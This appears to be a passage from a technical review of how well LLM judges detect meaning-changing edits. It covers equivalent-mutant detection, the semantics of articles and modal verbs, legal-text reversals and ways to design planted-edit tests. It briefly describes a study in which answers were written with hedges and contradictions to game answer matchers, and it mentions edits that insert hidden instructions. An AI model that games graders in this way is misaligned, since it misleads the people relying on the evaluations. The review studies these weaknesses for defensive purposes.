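Here the same swap changes the result in a tie, so tests without a tie would miss the change. For the list 3, 7, 7, the original returns position 1 and the new version returns position 2.

### Can a language model judge whether two programs are equivalent?

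The altered `largest` function is an equivalent mutant. In mutation testing, software engineers make small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing one operator, and check whether its tests detect each changed version, called a mutant. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can detect it. No algorithm can identify equivalent mutants in every program, so researchers have tried language models. The researchers' labelled examples closely resemble code swaps.

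Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, tested 13 kinds of model on mutants in Java and C. In some tests, a model answered a yes-or-no prompt without further training, and in others it first trained on about half of the labelled pairs. The published precision and recall are averages over the equivalent and non-equivalent classes, so they don't show the false-acceptance rate. However, the class sizes are known, and the counts behind the table below reproduce the published precision, recall and F1. In the table, precision is the share of "equivalent" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of equivalent mutants the model recognised.

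| Model | Language | Precision | Recall | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | Java | 48.9% | 9.2% | 1.7% (24 of 1,401) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, prompted | Java | 32.0% | 35.3% | 13.3% (187 of 1,401) |
| UniXCoder, trained | Java | 94.7% | 64.3% | 0.6% (9 of 1,401) |
| CodeT5+, trained | C | 97.6% | 96.7% | 12.1% (11 of 91) |

GPT-4 has a low false-acceptance rate because it answered "no" to 1,603 of the 1,650 Java pairs. The judge in Yoon and colleagues' baseline had the opposite bias, nearly always answering SAME, and its answers were just as uninformative. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

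The trained models' results depend heavily on the mix of examples. CodeT5+ has the higher precision, but it accepted a far larger share of the harmful mutants. About five-sixths of the C pairs are equivalent, in both training and testing, compared with about 15% of the Java pairs. A model trained mostly on harmless edits probably learns to accept edits, and its precision stays high because there are few harmful ones to accept. Training data for swap verifiers can have the same imbalance.

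Shu and colleagues also report accuracy for mutants that replace one comparison operator with another, such as "==" with "!=". In Java, UniXCoder classified 314 of 344 such mutants correctly, and the best prompted model classified 268 correctly.

Comments can mislead a judge even when the code is identical. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent plants privacy bugs and another checks whether each altered program is equivalent to the original. Both agents use Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers examined 381 altered programs by hand and found that 93 differed from the original only by an added comment, sometimes one describing a bug that wasn't there, which could easily mislead the judge. Removing comments before the comparison makes such pairs identical, so they no longer need a judge.

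In the same evaluation, the judge wrongly accepted 2 of 207 non-equivalent mutants (1.0%) when the researchers left out cases where it gave no answer, and 17 of 222 (7.7%) when they counted those cases as "equivalent". Counting them that way lowered precision from 0.97 to 0.79 and raised recall only from 0.44 to 0.47. With comments removed and identical code included, Foster and colleagues report a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.96. They attribute these high figures mainly to the mutants, most of which were either obviously different or obviously the same.

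Small changes in long programs are a harder test. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. On code for graphics processors, it accepted only 9.5% of the non-equivalent pairs, but these came from entirely different programs and should have been easy to reject. The researchers also took a pair that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent and deleted a line that makes parallel threads wait for each other. They tried this with two such lines, one at a time, and o3-mini still answered "equivalent" both times. It got both right when given a hint about the deleted lines. This supports marking the changed token in the prompt when the judge is assessing code, too.

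Those models are now almost two years old, and newer ones do much better. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models whether the programs in each of 200 pairs were equivalent, using two small invented languages. The models gave the right verdict 90.6% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol was right every time. But the test included no pairs that were not equivalent, which is the case that matters most here. A model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%, so the results don't measure false acceptance.

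In a second part of the study, the models had to write proofs of equivalence, broken into small claims about parts of the programs, and then judge whether such claims were true. An automatic solver checked the same claims. The models agreed with it 98.8% of the time, largely because most of the claims were true. Of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. The two strongest models agreed with the solver on more than 99.9% of claims, so most of these errors probably came from the other three.

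A judge can also reach the right verdict for a false reason. Opus 5.5 correctly judged two versions of a fractal-drawing loop equivalent, but its explanation relied on two variables having the same values in both versions at the start of each pass. When the researchers traced a run by hand, the variables were 0 and 0 in one version and 5 and 0 in the other. Reading a judge's explanation is therefore a weak check unless someone also tests its steps.

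For labelling swaps, it is safer to ask a model for something a program can verify. To support the label "changes behaviour", the model can propose an input on which the two versions differ, and running both on that input will show whether they do. To support the label "equivalent", it can write a proof for a checker. In Wang and colleagues' study, the share of tasks with an accepted proof rose from 56.4% to about 80% with feedback from the checker. Their checker handles only the two invented languages, so for Python an auditor will usually have to settle for a thorough search that finds no difference.

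## General-reasoning answers: articles, determiners, modal verbs and punctuation

Checking a swap in prose means comparing what the two versions claim, because prose can't be run like code. Yoon and colleagues list swaps that SelfJudge often accepted on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, history and algebra. The swaps come from the reasoning that the model writes before it picks an answer. Most exchange punctuation marks or small words such as "a" and "the".

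Yoon and colleagues argue that these changes "do not compromise the informational content or reasoning quality" of a response. They single out the swaps between "a" and "the" as a sign that SelfJudge recognises expressions with identical meaning. This list also leaves out the surrounding text, and nobody labelled its swaps by hand. The table below makes the best case for eight of them, with invented sentences in which the swap is harmless:

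| Swap | Times accepted | Target model's wording | Wording after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let" → "we" | 7 | "First, let us define the terms" | "First, we define the terms" |
| "validity" → "correct" | 6 | "To determine the validity of the statements" | "To determine the correct answer" |
| "a" → "the" | 5 | "This is a result of inflation" | "This is the result of inflation" |
| "the" → "a" | 5 | "The patient went to the hospital" | "The patient went to a hospital" |
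| "must" → "is" | 3 | "So x must be 3" | "So x is 3" |
| "the" → "its" | 2 | "The cell copies the DNA" | "The cell copies its DNA" |
| "a" → "every" | 2 | "A square is a rectangle" | "Every square is a rectangle" |
| "because" → full stop and new paragraph | 2 | "It is false because 9 is not prime" | "It is false." Then: "The number 9 is not prime." |

Many MMLU questions involve judging whether each of two statements is true, so answers are likely to contain sentences like these. The chosen option will seldom depend on a single article, determiner or modal verb, although SelfJudge's faster setting lowered accuracy on the benchmark by 2.3 percentage points.

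But some of the swaps work only because the rest of the sentence changes too. "Validity" and "correct" are different parts of speech, so swapping only that word gives the ungrammatical "determine the correct of the statements". The two phrases in the table serve the same purpose, but the swapped words don't have the same meaning.

SelfJudge twice accepted a change from "a" to "an", which can make the model choose a different noun even though it looks even more harmless. If the target model would have written "a decrease in demand", accepting "an" rules out "decrease" as the next word. The model might then continue with "an overall decrease" or "an increase". An auditor therefore has to compare the whole phrase that follows an article.

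### When "a" and "the" make different claims

Changing "Drought was a cause of the decline" to "Drought was the cause of the decline" rules out other causes, which the original sentence allowed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) sets out Bertrand Russell's classic account of "a" and "the". On this account, "An F is G" means only that something is both F and G, while "The F is G" means that there is an F, there is at most one F, and every F is G. So "The side effect of this drug is nausea" entails "A side effect of this drug is nausea", but not the reverse. Changing "a" to "the" therefore adds a claim that may be false, and the opposite edit removes it.

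Many linguists instead follow Gottlob Frege and treat uniqueness as a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. Heim, in *Definiteness and indefiniteness*, calls the combination of Frege's view of "the" and Russell's view of "a" the best-known approach in formal semantics. Presuppositions usually survive negation, so "The side effect is not serious" still takes for granted that there is only one side effect. A judge that checks only what the sentence asserts could miss this presupposition.

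The uniqueness is relative to the context. "The dog is barking" is a perfectly good sentence in a world with many dogs. Coppock (2022), in *On Definite Descriptions*, discusses several cases that help to sort harmless swaps from harmful ones:

- **Something already mentioned.** In "A glass broke last night; the glass had been very expensive", the second article points back to the broken glass. Changing it to "a" suggests a second glass.
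- **Loose uses.** "Take the elevator" is normal in a building with several elevators. "Take an elevator" gives the same instruction.

Swapping "a" for "the" can also be harmless when the facts make both versions true. "3 is a solution of 2x = 6" and "3 is the solution of 2x = 6" are both true, because the equation has only one solution. If the equation is x² = 9, only the version with "a" is true, because −3 is also a solution.

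Using "a" instead of "the" can mislead even when both versions are true. Dayal (2024) illustrates the principle of Maximize Presupposition, by which speakers prefer "the" wherever its presupposition holds. This is why "A sun is shining" sounds wrong, and why "Paris is a capital of France", though true, suggests that France has others. The Paris sentence passes the correctness standard, but a reader could reject it under the same-meaning standard.

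Someone who reads that drought was "the cause" will believe that it was the only one, and users of a language model act on what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival theories in which "a" and "the" differ only in what they communicate in context, not in their literal meaning. These theories favour Yoon and colleagues, but they don't change what the reader will believe.

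An auditor can test an article swap by adding a clause about another thing of the same kind. "Drought was a cause of the decline, and overfishing was another" makes sense, but "Drought was the cause of the decline, and overfishing was another" contradicts itself, so the swap changes the claim. In the elevator example, "and there was another next to it" fits both versions. If the text has already mentioned the thing, the auditor should also check whether both versions still refer to it.

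Negation makes the claim with "a" the stronger one. "Drought was not a cause" rules drought out, while "drought was not the cause" can still be true if drought contributed.

When an edit changes "the" to "its", the auditor should ask who or what the owner is in each version. The edit is safe if only one owner is possible, as with a cell and its DNA. But "the court upheld the ruling" usually refers to a lower court's decision, while "the court upheld its ruling" refers to the court's own.

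SelfJudge's training labels are unlikely to reflect these differences. Suppose the target model gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and "the" 0.4, and the next 20 tokens together are 10% less probable after "the". The likelihood score is log(0.4/0.5) + log(0.9), or about −0.33, slightly better than the −0.39 for changing "March" to "May" in the earlier example.

### Tests for other small words

Adding a sentence works for other swaps too. The auditor looks for an addition that makes sense after one version and contradicts the other, much as a tester looks for an input that separates two programs:

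| Kind of swap | Original | After the swap | Addition | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | "Every juror must be impartial" | "Every juror is impartial" | "but this one is biased" | Original only |
| Modal verb | "The tenant must give notice" | "The tenant may give notice" | "but does not have to" | Swapped version only |
| Quantifier | "A student solved the problem" | "Every student solved the problem" | "but the others did not" | Original only |
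| Connective | "The bank failed because rates rose" | "The bank failed. Rates rose" | "but that was not why" | Swapped version only |
| Comma | "The drugs that cause drowsiness need a label" | "The drugs, which cause drowsiness, need a label" | "but the other drugs do not" | Original only |

"Must" can express a rule or a conclusion. In the sentence about jurors it expresses a rule, which people can break, so replacing it with "is" changes the claim. In "so x must be 3", it marks a conclusion, and changing "must be" to "is" is harmless, at least in mathematics, because "but x is not 3" contradicts both versions. In a medical answer, though, "the cause must be an infection" shows that the writer inferred the cause, and changing it to "the cause is an infection" removes that information.

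Similarly, changing "a" to "every" preserves the meaning of general statements such as "A square is a rectangle", because "a" already covers every square. But if "a student" refers to one particular student, the same change makes a much larger claim.

Replacing "because" with a full stop removes the stated causal link, though readers will often infer it, and the model may restore it by starting the next sentence with "This is because". The meaning can change much more after a negation. "The species did not decline because people hunted it" can mean that the species declined for some other reason, but with a full stop in place of "because", it means that the species did not decline.

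In the example about drugs, the target model would have written "that", but the draft model proposes a comma. The comma leads naturally to "which cause drowsiness", so the sentence now covers all the drugs instead of some of them. Yoon and colleagues also describe changing a comma to a full stop as a minor formatting difference. It usually is, but in "The contract is void, unless the buyer accepts the delay", a full stop after "void" cuts off the exception. The auditor should check whether the text up to the new full stop is true on its own, and then whether the next sentence restores what is missing.

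As with program tests, finding no contradiction doesn't prove that the two versions mean the same. Adding sentences also misses differences in what the versions merely suggest, as when "a capital of France" suggests that France has more than one. Auditors should record the sentence they added so that a second person can check whether it contradicts one version. A language model can propose additions, but a person should confirm them.

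### One-word reversals in legal text

Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, offers direct evidence on how judges handle words like "must". Baral took sentences in French from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, and made one small edit to each. In 310 of the 373 pairs, the edit clearly changed who has a duty, what the law covers or how much is at stake:

- "doit" (must) and "peut" (may) changed places
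- "l'assuré" (the insured) and "l'assureur" (the insurer) changed places
- the negation "ne … pas" disappeared
- an amount became ten times larger
- "tous les" (all) became "certains" (some)
- "avant" (before) and "après" (after) changed places

The rest included less clear-cut changes, such as swapping "et" (and) with "ou" (or). A grammar check removed edits that produced bad French, so a scorer couldn't find the remaining edits just by noticing an awkward sentence. Token overlap between an edited sentence and its original averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

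People often check a similarity measure by confirming that it gives its highest score to identical texts and its lowest to unrelated ones. Baral points out that simply counting shared words passes both checks, and so introduces a third measurement, the margin:

margin = (score for identical text − score for edited text) / (score for identical text − score for unrelated text)

A margin near 0 means that the scorer treats the reversed sentence almost like the original. A margin of 1 means that it treats the sentence as unrelated. Here are five of the 13 scorers, with their average scores:

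| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin | Edited scored below identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3% |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3% |
| Shared tokens | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2% |
| BERTScore (one version) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 11.3% |

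The seven measures that compare a model's internal representations of the texts, including BERTScore, had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. All seven scored every edited sentence below its original, but by so little that any cutoff strict enough to reject the reversals would probably also reject most harmless rewording.

Two-way entailment did much better, but it also gave unchanged sentences an average score of only about 0.78. Just 1.3% of them scored above 0.99, so a verifier with that cutoff would reject almost every unchanged sentence.

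Some edits were harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 scorers, the margin was 0.333 for a missing negation, 0.153 for changing "all" to "some", 0.069 for swapping "and" with "or", and 0.035 for swapping the insurer with the insured. Most of the scorers respond mainly to overlap, so these averages are a poor guide to what a prompted judge would miss.

The judge, deepseek-chat, scored each pair out of ten and deducted a point for each legal error. That rubric explains much of its leniency, because a reversed duty counts as one error and so loses only one point. The edited sentences averaged 6.69. When Baral varied the prompt's wording, the margin was 0.421 with a prompt that followed the rubric and 0.687 with a bare instruction, which put the judge level with two-way entailment. Repeating the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002.

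The judge also scored the two directions differently. Sentences where "must" became "may" averaged 4.72, and those where "may" became "must" averaged 8.02. Baral concludes that the judge was rating how serious a change was rather than whether the law stayed the same. An auditor who tests only one direction could easily misjudge how often a judge misses such swaps.

The last column of the table implies that this judge's false-acceptance rate would have been at least about 14%, even under a rule that accepted only perfect tens. The judge scored identical pairs at 10.00 on average, and about 51 of the 373 edited sentences did not score below their originals, so those sentences must have received essentially full marks. The margin can't give this rate because it averages scores and sets no cutoff.

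Agreement with people on ordinary rewrites didn't guarantee sensitivity to these edits. Baral compared the scorers with five law students' ratings of 297 simplified insurance clauses. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.755 with the students' average rating, higher than the 0.597 between one student and the average of the others. But the students marked down omissions, which tend to shorten a clause, so the difference in length alone had a correlation of 0.641, even though it can't distinguish "must" from "may".

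Baral decided that LexFlip's edits change the law, and no lawyers rated them. More importantly, the test includes no harmless paraphrases as a control, so a scorer could get a large margin by reacting to any change in a modal verb or quantifier. Entailment classifiers train on many examples built from negations, quantifiers and opposites, so two-way entailment may have reached 0.670 because its classifier had trained on similar edits. Baral also tested only one judge model, on French statutes.

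### Comparing free-text answers with a reference

A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with its grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to mark answers as correct or incorrect against a supplied reference, then replaced some references with false ones. For example, they changed the reference for a question about what makes up Iceland from "volcanoes" to "glaciers". The judge should reject an answer that names volcanoes, even though that answer is true.

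The table gives error rates for six of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, where GPT-5 had written plausible false references:

| Judge | False answer accepted, true reference | True answer accepted, false reference | False answer rejected, matching false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5% | 70.9% | 1.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.6% | 59.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 36.5% | 5.9% |
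| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 1.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

All six judges missed more conflicts when the answer was true and the reference was false. SciQ was especially hard. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, Qwen-2.5-72B missed only 7.7% of conflicts, whether the reference was true or false.

In a swap audit, the original response serves as the reference. If it contains a mistake and the draft model's token corrects it, the meaning has changed, but the judge may accept the swap because the new text is true. If both versions contain the same mistake in different words, a judge like GPT-4o may reject the swap because the text is false. Auditors should therefore report error rates separately for correct and incorrect originals.

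Changing the prompt helped only partly. For GPT-4o on SciQ, replacing the references with random answers of the same type lowered accuracy by 48.7 percentage points. Telling the model to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. With the plausible references, reasoning reduced the loss slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

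A swap can also make a response contradict itself, for example if "March" appears in one sentence and "May" in a later one. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested self-contradictory answers in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. They had models write some answers that began with the right option and later presented a wrong one as equally valid, some that hedged between several options, and some that were just long. Four fairly small models then compared each answer with a reference.

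These answers mostly scored lower than plain ones. The main exception was with the smallest judge, Gemma-2-2B, which accepted every answer in some groups of questions. The lower scores are encouraging, but they don't show how many contradictory answers the judges accepted. The plain answers were often wrong, so an answer type can score below them on average and still be accepted fairly often.

Khatore and colleagues also compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, hedging turned a rejection into an acceptance on at most 9.4% of questions. With graded scores, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, depending on the models. Part of that gap arises because they counted any rise in a graded score as a success, however small. Still, a yes-or-no question is the safer choice, because a graded score reflects everything that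 matches, and nearly everything still matches after a single swap.

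## Testing a judge with planted edits

SelfJudge's lists of accepted swaps can't give an error rate, because nobody recorded which of those swaps changed the meaning. An auditor can get around this with planted edits, which are edits made on purpose so that the auditor already knows their effect on the meaning. The test goes like this:

1. Take a response and find a word that has both a harmless and a harmful replacement. In "The trial began in March", "began" will do.
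2. Write one version of each kind, changing about the same amount of text at the same place. Here "started" preserves the meaning and "ended" changes it.
3. Ask people who don't know which edit is which to confirm both labels, and drop any pair on which they disagree.
4. Show the judge the original next to one edited version at a time. Shuffle the pairs, and give no hint of which text is the original or which kind of edit the other contains.
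5. Record the false-rejection rate on the harmless edits and the false-acceptance rate on the harmful ones.

A few pairs of identical texts are worth adding, because a judge that calls those different has a fault unrelated to the edits.

Meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits need to match in size and position, or the judge can tell them apart without understanding them. If every edit that preserves meaning adds a comma and every edit that changes meaning rewrites a sentence, a program that counts changed characters will get a perfect score.

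### Why the test needs both kinds of edit

A judge that always answers "same" passes any test made only of harmless edits, such as paraphrases and layout changes. Likewise, a judge that answers "different" whenever anything has changed would pass a test such as LexFlip, which contains only harmful edits.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that a judge's accuracy on harmless edits puts no limit on its accuracy on harmful ones. Averaging the two accuracies doesn't solve this, because a judge that calls every edit harmless and one that calls every edit harmful both get 50%.

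Real judges can also have the same accuracy and opposite faults. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had a language model edit records of AI agents at work. Some edits made the agent break a rule, and others made it comply. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of 32 records correctly:

| Judge | Planted violations missed | Compliant records wrongly flagged |
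|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

With only 16 records of each kind, these differences could be due to chance. But if they held up in a larger test, Gemini would be the better choice when false acceptances matter most.

### Edits that strengthen a claim

Chen and colleagues ran the fullest test with both kinds of edit. They started from scientific sentences that claimed exactly what the evidence supported. The harmful edits did not change the facts but made the sentence claim too much. Some widened the claim, for example from "this basin" to "all basins", and others made it firmer, such as by removing "may". The harmless edits changed the layout, the order of clauses or the level of formality. All edits had to stay within 10% of the original length.

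Seven judges graded how well the sentences fitted their evidence. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts with a cutoff of their own, set so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. This makes the comparison fair, because a judge can always catch more harmful edits by also rejecting more harmless ones. Here are the averages over the seven judges:

| Edit | Pairs | Verdict changed |
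|---|---|---|
| *Wider claim:* stronger quantifier ("some" → "all") | 31 | 44.5% |
| *Wider claim:* extended to a neighbouring field | 25 | 44.5% |
| *Wider claim:* one observation becomes a general rule | 26 | 35.8% |
| *Wider claim:* larger population | 34 | 29.9% |
| *Firmer claim:* condition removed | 33 | 37.9% |
| *Firmer claim:* intensifier added ("substantially") | 49 | 23.5% |
| *Firmer claim:* hedge removed | 48 | 21.0% |
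| *Harmless:* clauses reordered | 22 | 8.4% |
| *Harmless:* more formal wording | 54 | 5.3% |
| *Harmless:* layout changed | 20 | 2.9% |

Overall, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the harmful ones. They were worst at noticing when a hedge had been removed, which a one-token swap of a modal verb can do.

The other 68% is not a false-acceptance rate for swaps, though, because Chen and colleagues asked the judges to grade claims against evidence, not to say whether two sentences mean the same. A judge asked to compare two sentences can check their wording directly, so it may well notice more swaps.

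The judges varied widely. At its cutoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56.1% of the harmful edits, and Llama 4 Scout on 9.3%. Haiku was also the least consistent, giving the same sentence the same grade again only 41% of the time. Most of its changed verdicts on harmful edits must still be responses to the edits rather than noise, because noise would affect the harmless edits too, and Haiku changed its verdict on only 8.3% of those.

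The harmless edits were harder to write than the harmful ones. Three annotators labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the edited one. They confirmed 246 of the 288 harmful edits but only 96 of the 190 harmless ones. Nearly all the losses came from two types of edit that added words. At first, the model that wrote them padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which sound like filler but add a claim. A program that searched for such phrases solved the problem after instructions to the model had failed.

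Even then, the annotators disagreed about explanatory additions, such as expanding "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". Two almost always thought the addition left the claim unchanged, while the third usually thought it changed the claim. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit, which is better than counting a judge's verdict as an error when people can't agree on the right answer.

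Having a language model check the planted edits saves money, but it can remove the edits that models miss. In an early version of their study, Chen and colleagues included a harmful edit only if a model judged that it had strengthened the claim. The model rejected all 12 firmer claims it was shown, each time judging that something had changed but that the change didn't matter. If the researchers had kept that filter, the test would have contained only edits that a model can already detect, and every judge would have looked better than it was. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses two language models as a filter and warns that the edits they accept may be a selective subset.

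### Controls

Six things besides the meaning of an edit can influence the verdict:

| Control | What to do |
|---|---|
| Edit length | Change about the same number of characters in both edits, and check this again after dropping pairs |
| Position | Spread the edits over the start, middle and end of the text |
| Surrounding text | Use the same amount and kind of context that the judge will get in real use |
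| Order of presentation | Show each pair both ways round |
| Repeated runs | Ask the identical question at least twice |
| Wording of the question | Use at least two phrasings that ask for the same decision |

Edit length needs a second check after pairs are dropped, because dropping them can undo the matching. In Chen and colleagues' final set, the typical size of the length change was almost the same for both kinds of harmful edit, at 5.0% for wider claims and 5.3% for firmer ones. But the wider claims had mostly become longer and the firmer ones shorter, so a judge that favored longer sentences could have treated the two groups differently. The researchers found that the judges did slightly favor longer sentences, but this would have made the wider claims harder to catch, so it can't explain why the judges caught more of them.

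### Position and surrounding text

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's similarity score depends on where an edit appears and what surrounds it. They took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one sentence by adding "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name, place or date. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. Seven models scored the similarity of the original and edited passages from 0 to 100. The researchers tested all 4,200 combinations of model, edit, context and position on at least 100 documents each.

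GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave lower scores when the edit came in the first half, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points. For the other five models, the difference was at most about one point when the context came from the same article.

Putting edited sentences in unrelated context raised their average score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and edit, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that edits look worse in the original context because they contradict it. If so, a test that pastes edited sentences into random text will make the judge look more lenient than it is in real use.

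Scores rose as the passage got longer. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 90 or more to 99% of pairs, and GPT-4o to 16%. A verifier that accepted scores of 90 or more would therefore pass almost every negation if it used Sol as the judge. Even with no context, Sol gave a sentence and its negation an average score of 52.

These scores may not be mistakes, because the main prompt's scale gave a lot of weight to shared subject matter, and a negated sentence is still about the same subject. The study is better evidence about how scores shift than about whether judges recognise a change of meaning.

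It also has no meaning-preserving edits. All seven models gave their lowest scores to negation, but every negation inserted the word "not", so they may have been reacting to the word rather than the change in meaning. A matched pair of edits would separate these explanations. If the original is "The valve was open", then "The valve was not shut" keeps the meaning and "The valve was not open" reverses it, so a judge that penalises both equally is reacting to the word.

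### Order, repeated runs and wording

A judge asked whether two texts mean the same thing should give the same answer whichever text comes first, so showing it each pair in both orders reveals some errors without any labels. Varying the order also prevents a more basic mistake in test design. In a version of the *JudgeSense* test that Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) later withdrew, the right answer came first whenever a judge had to choose between two candidates, so a judge that always answered "A" got all of those questions right.

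Their new version tests whether rewording the question changes the verdict. It has 880 items in four tasks, and 25 judges from six providers answered each item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. The difference between the two wordings alone would exaggerate the effect, because a judge may change its answer even when the question stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore subtract:

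effect of wording = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical runs

For example, if a judge agrees with itself on 98% of identical runs and 91% of reworded ones, rewording lowers its agreement by 7 points. Another judge might agree with itself on 70% of identical runs and 68% of reworded ones. This second judge is less reliable, even though its agreement falls by only 2 points, because its agreement was already low. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when agreement between identical runs is below 90%.

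Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement dropped most when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, and that drop was about three times the next largest. In the other tasks, judges chose between two answers. This difference is another reason to ask judges "same or different?" instead of asking for a score.

The withdrawn version made a second, easily repeated mistake: one wording of the question reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the disagreement for every judge. "Do these texts mean the same?" and "Do these texts differ in meaning?" need opposite answers, so an auditor who uses both has to reverse one set of answers before comparing them.

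Scores can vary a lot between runs. When Aksoy and colleagues' models scored the same sentence pairs twice, the two scores matched exactly for 19% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. These differences were larger than most of the position effects in the same study, so detecting those effects required averaging over many documents. Taking a majority vote over several runs should make a judge more consistent, but Chen and colleagues predict that it won't help the judge detect more of the harmful edits. They haven't tested this yet.

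The wording of the prompt can also change what the judge measures. Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma three other prompts. Removing the descriptions of the score ranges raised the average score for negated passages from 81 to 91 and cut the position effect for negation from 6.0 points to 0.9. A scale that reserved its top level for texts that "mean the same thing" lowered the average to 64, but Gemma still gave the top level to 75% of the edits that swapped "and" and "or".

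The last prompt asked Gemma to break each passage into short factual statements, and a program then counted how many statements the two passages shared. Gemma extracted different statements from the same text on different runs, so identical passages scored only 58 on average. An edited passage scored higher than an identical one about 40% of the time. Without the identical pairs, a reader could have mistaken the low scores for edited passages for strictness.

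### Tests with larger edits

Judge Reliability Harness is free software that generates test edits for any judge. One test, which Dev and colleagues call a label flip, rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses. Other tests paraphrase the response, make it longer or shorter, or change only blank lines, spaces or indentation. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and a person reviewed them.

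Dev and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, using ten responses from each of three benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench ask whether a response is harmful, and PERSUADE asks for an essay grade from 1 to 6. Here are the averages over the four judges:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text, judged again | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
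| Blank lines changed | 72.5% | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Spaces within lines changed | 82.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Indentation changed | 80.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrases do, but the table only weakly supports this. On FORTRESS, paraphrases disrupted judges more. On PERSUADE, the judges did about as badly on unchanged essays as on essays with a new layout, so the layout can't be the main cause of their errors. The percentages generally measure how often the judge gave the expected verdict, not how often it repeated its own. A judge that gives an essay a 3 before and after the edit therefore fails both times if the expected grade is 4.

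Each test has ten responses, so one verdict changes a judge's result by 10 percentage points. Some HarmBench figures, such as 53.33% for one judge, can't come from ten single verdicts, so it is unclear how many verdicts they are based on.

The label flips are the closest edits here to harmful ones, and an average of 50% on FORTRESS is poor. But a label flip can rewrite much of a response, while a layout change only moves some spaces. With edits this different in size, the software can't measure how well a judge tells a harmless token from a harmful one.

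*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a collection of 68 edits for testing how language models handle messy input, nearly all meant to preserve meaning. Tran checked this by having Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts. The model answered "same" for all the formatting edits and 74% of the word-level edits, which include typos, synonyms and missing small words. It answered "same" an average of 15% of the time for a control group of edits that do change the content.

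The control group shows that the judge didn't answer "same" every time. But its edits change the task or insert hidden instructions, which is much easier to notice than "a" becoming "the". The 74% is also ambiguous, because the judge may have rejected harmless edits or some of the edits may really have changed the meaning. Only human labels could show which. All 313 pairs also came from just six original texts.

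Tran also measures edit distance, or how much of the text has changed, to guard against a judge that approves any two texts that look alike. A verdict of "same" is more informative when the distance is large. This works for paraphrases, but a one-token swap always leaves the texts nearly identical, so only equally small edits that do change the meaning can expose such a judge.

One published example suggests the judge was lenient. It answered "same" when a question beginning "What is the capital of France" was changed to begin "Why did the capital of France". Both questions are cut short in print, so the full versions may be closer in meaning than they appear.

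### When models pass over a decisive word

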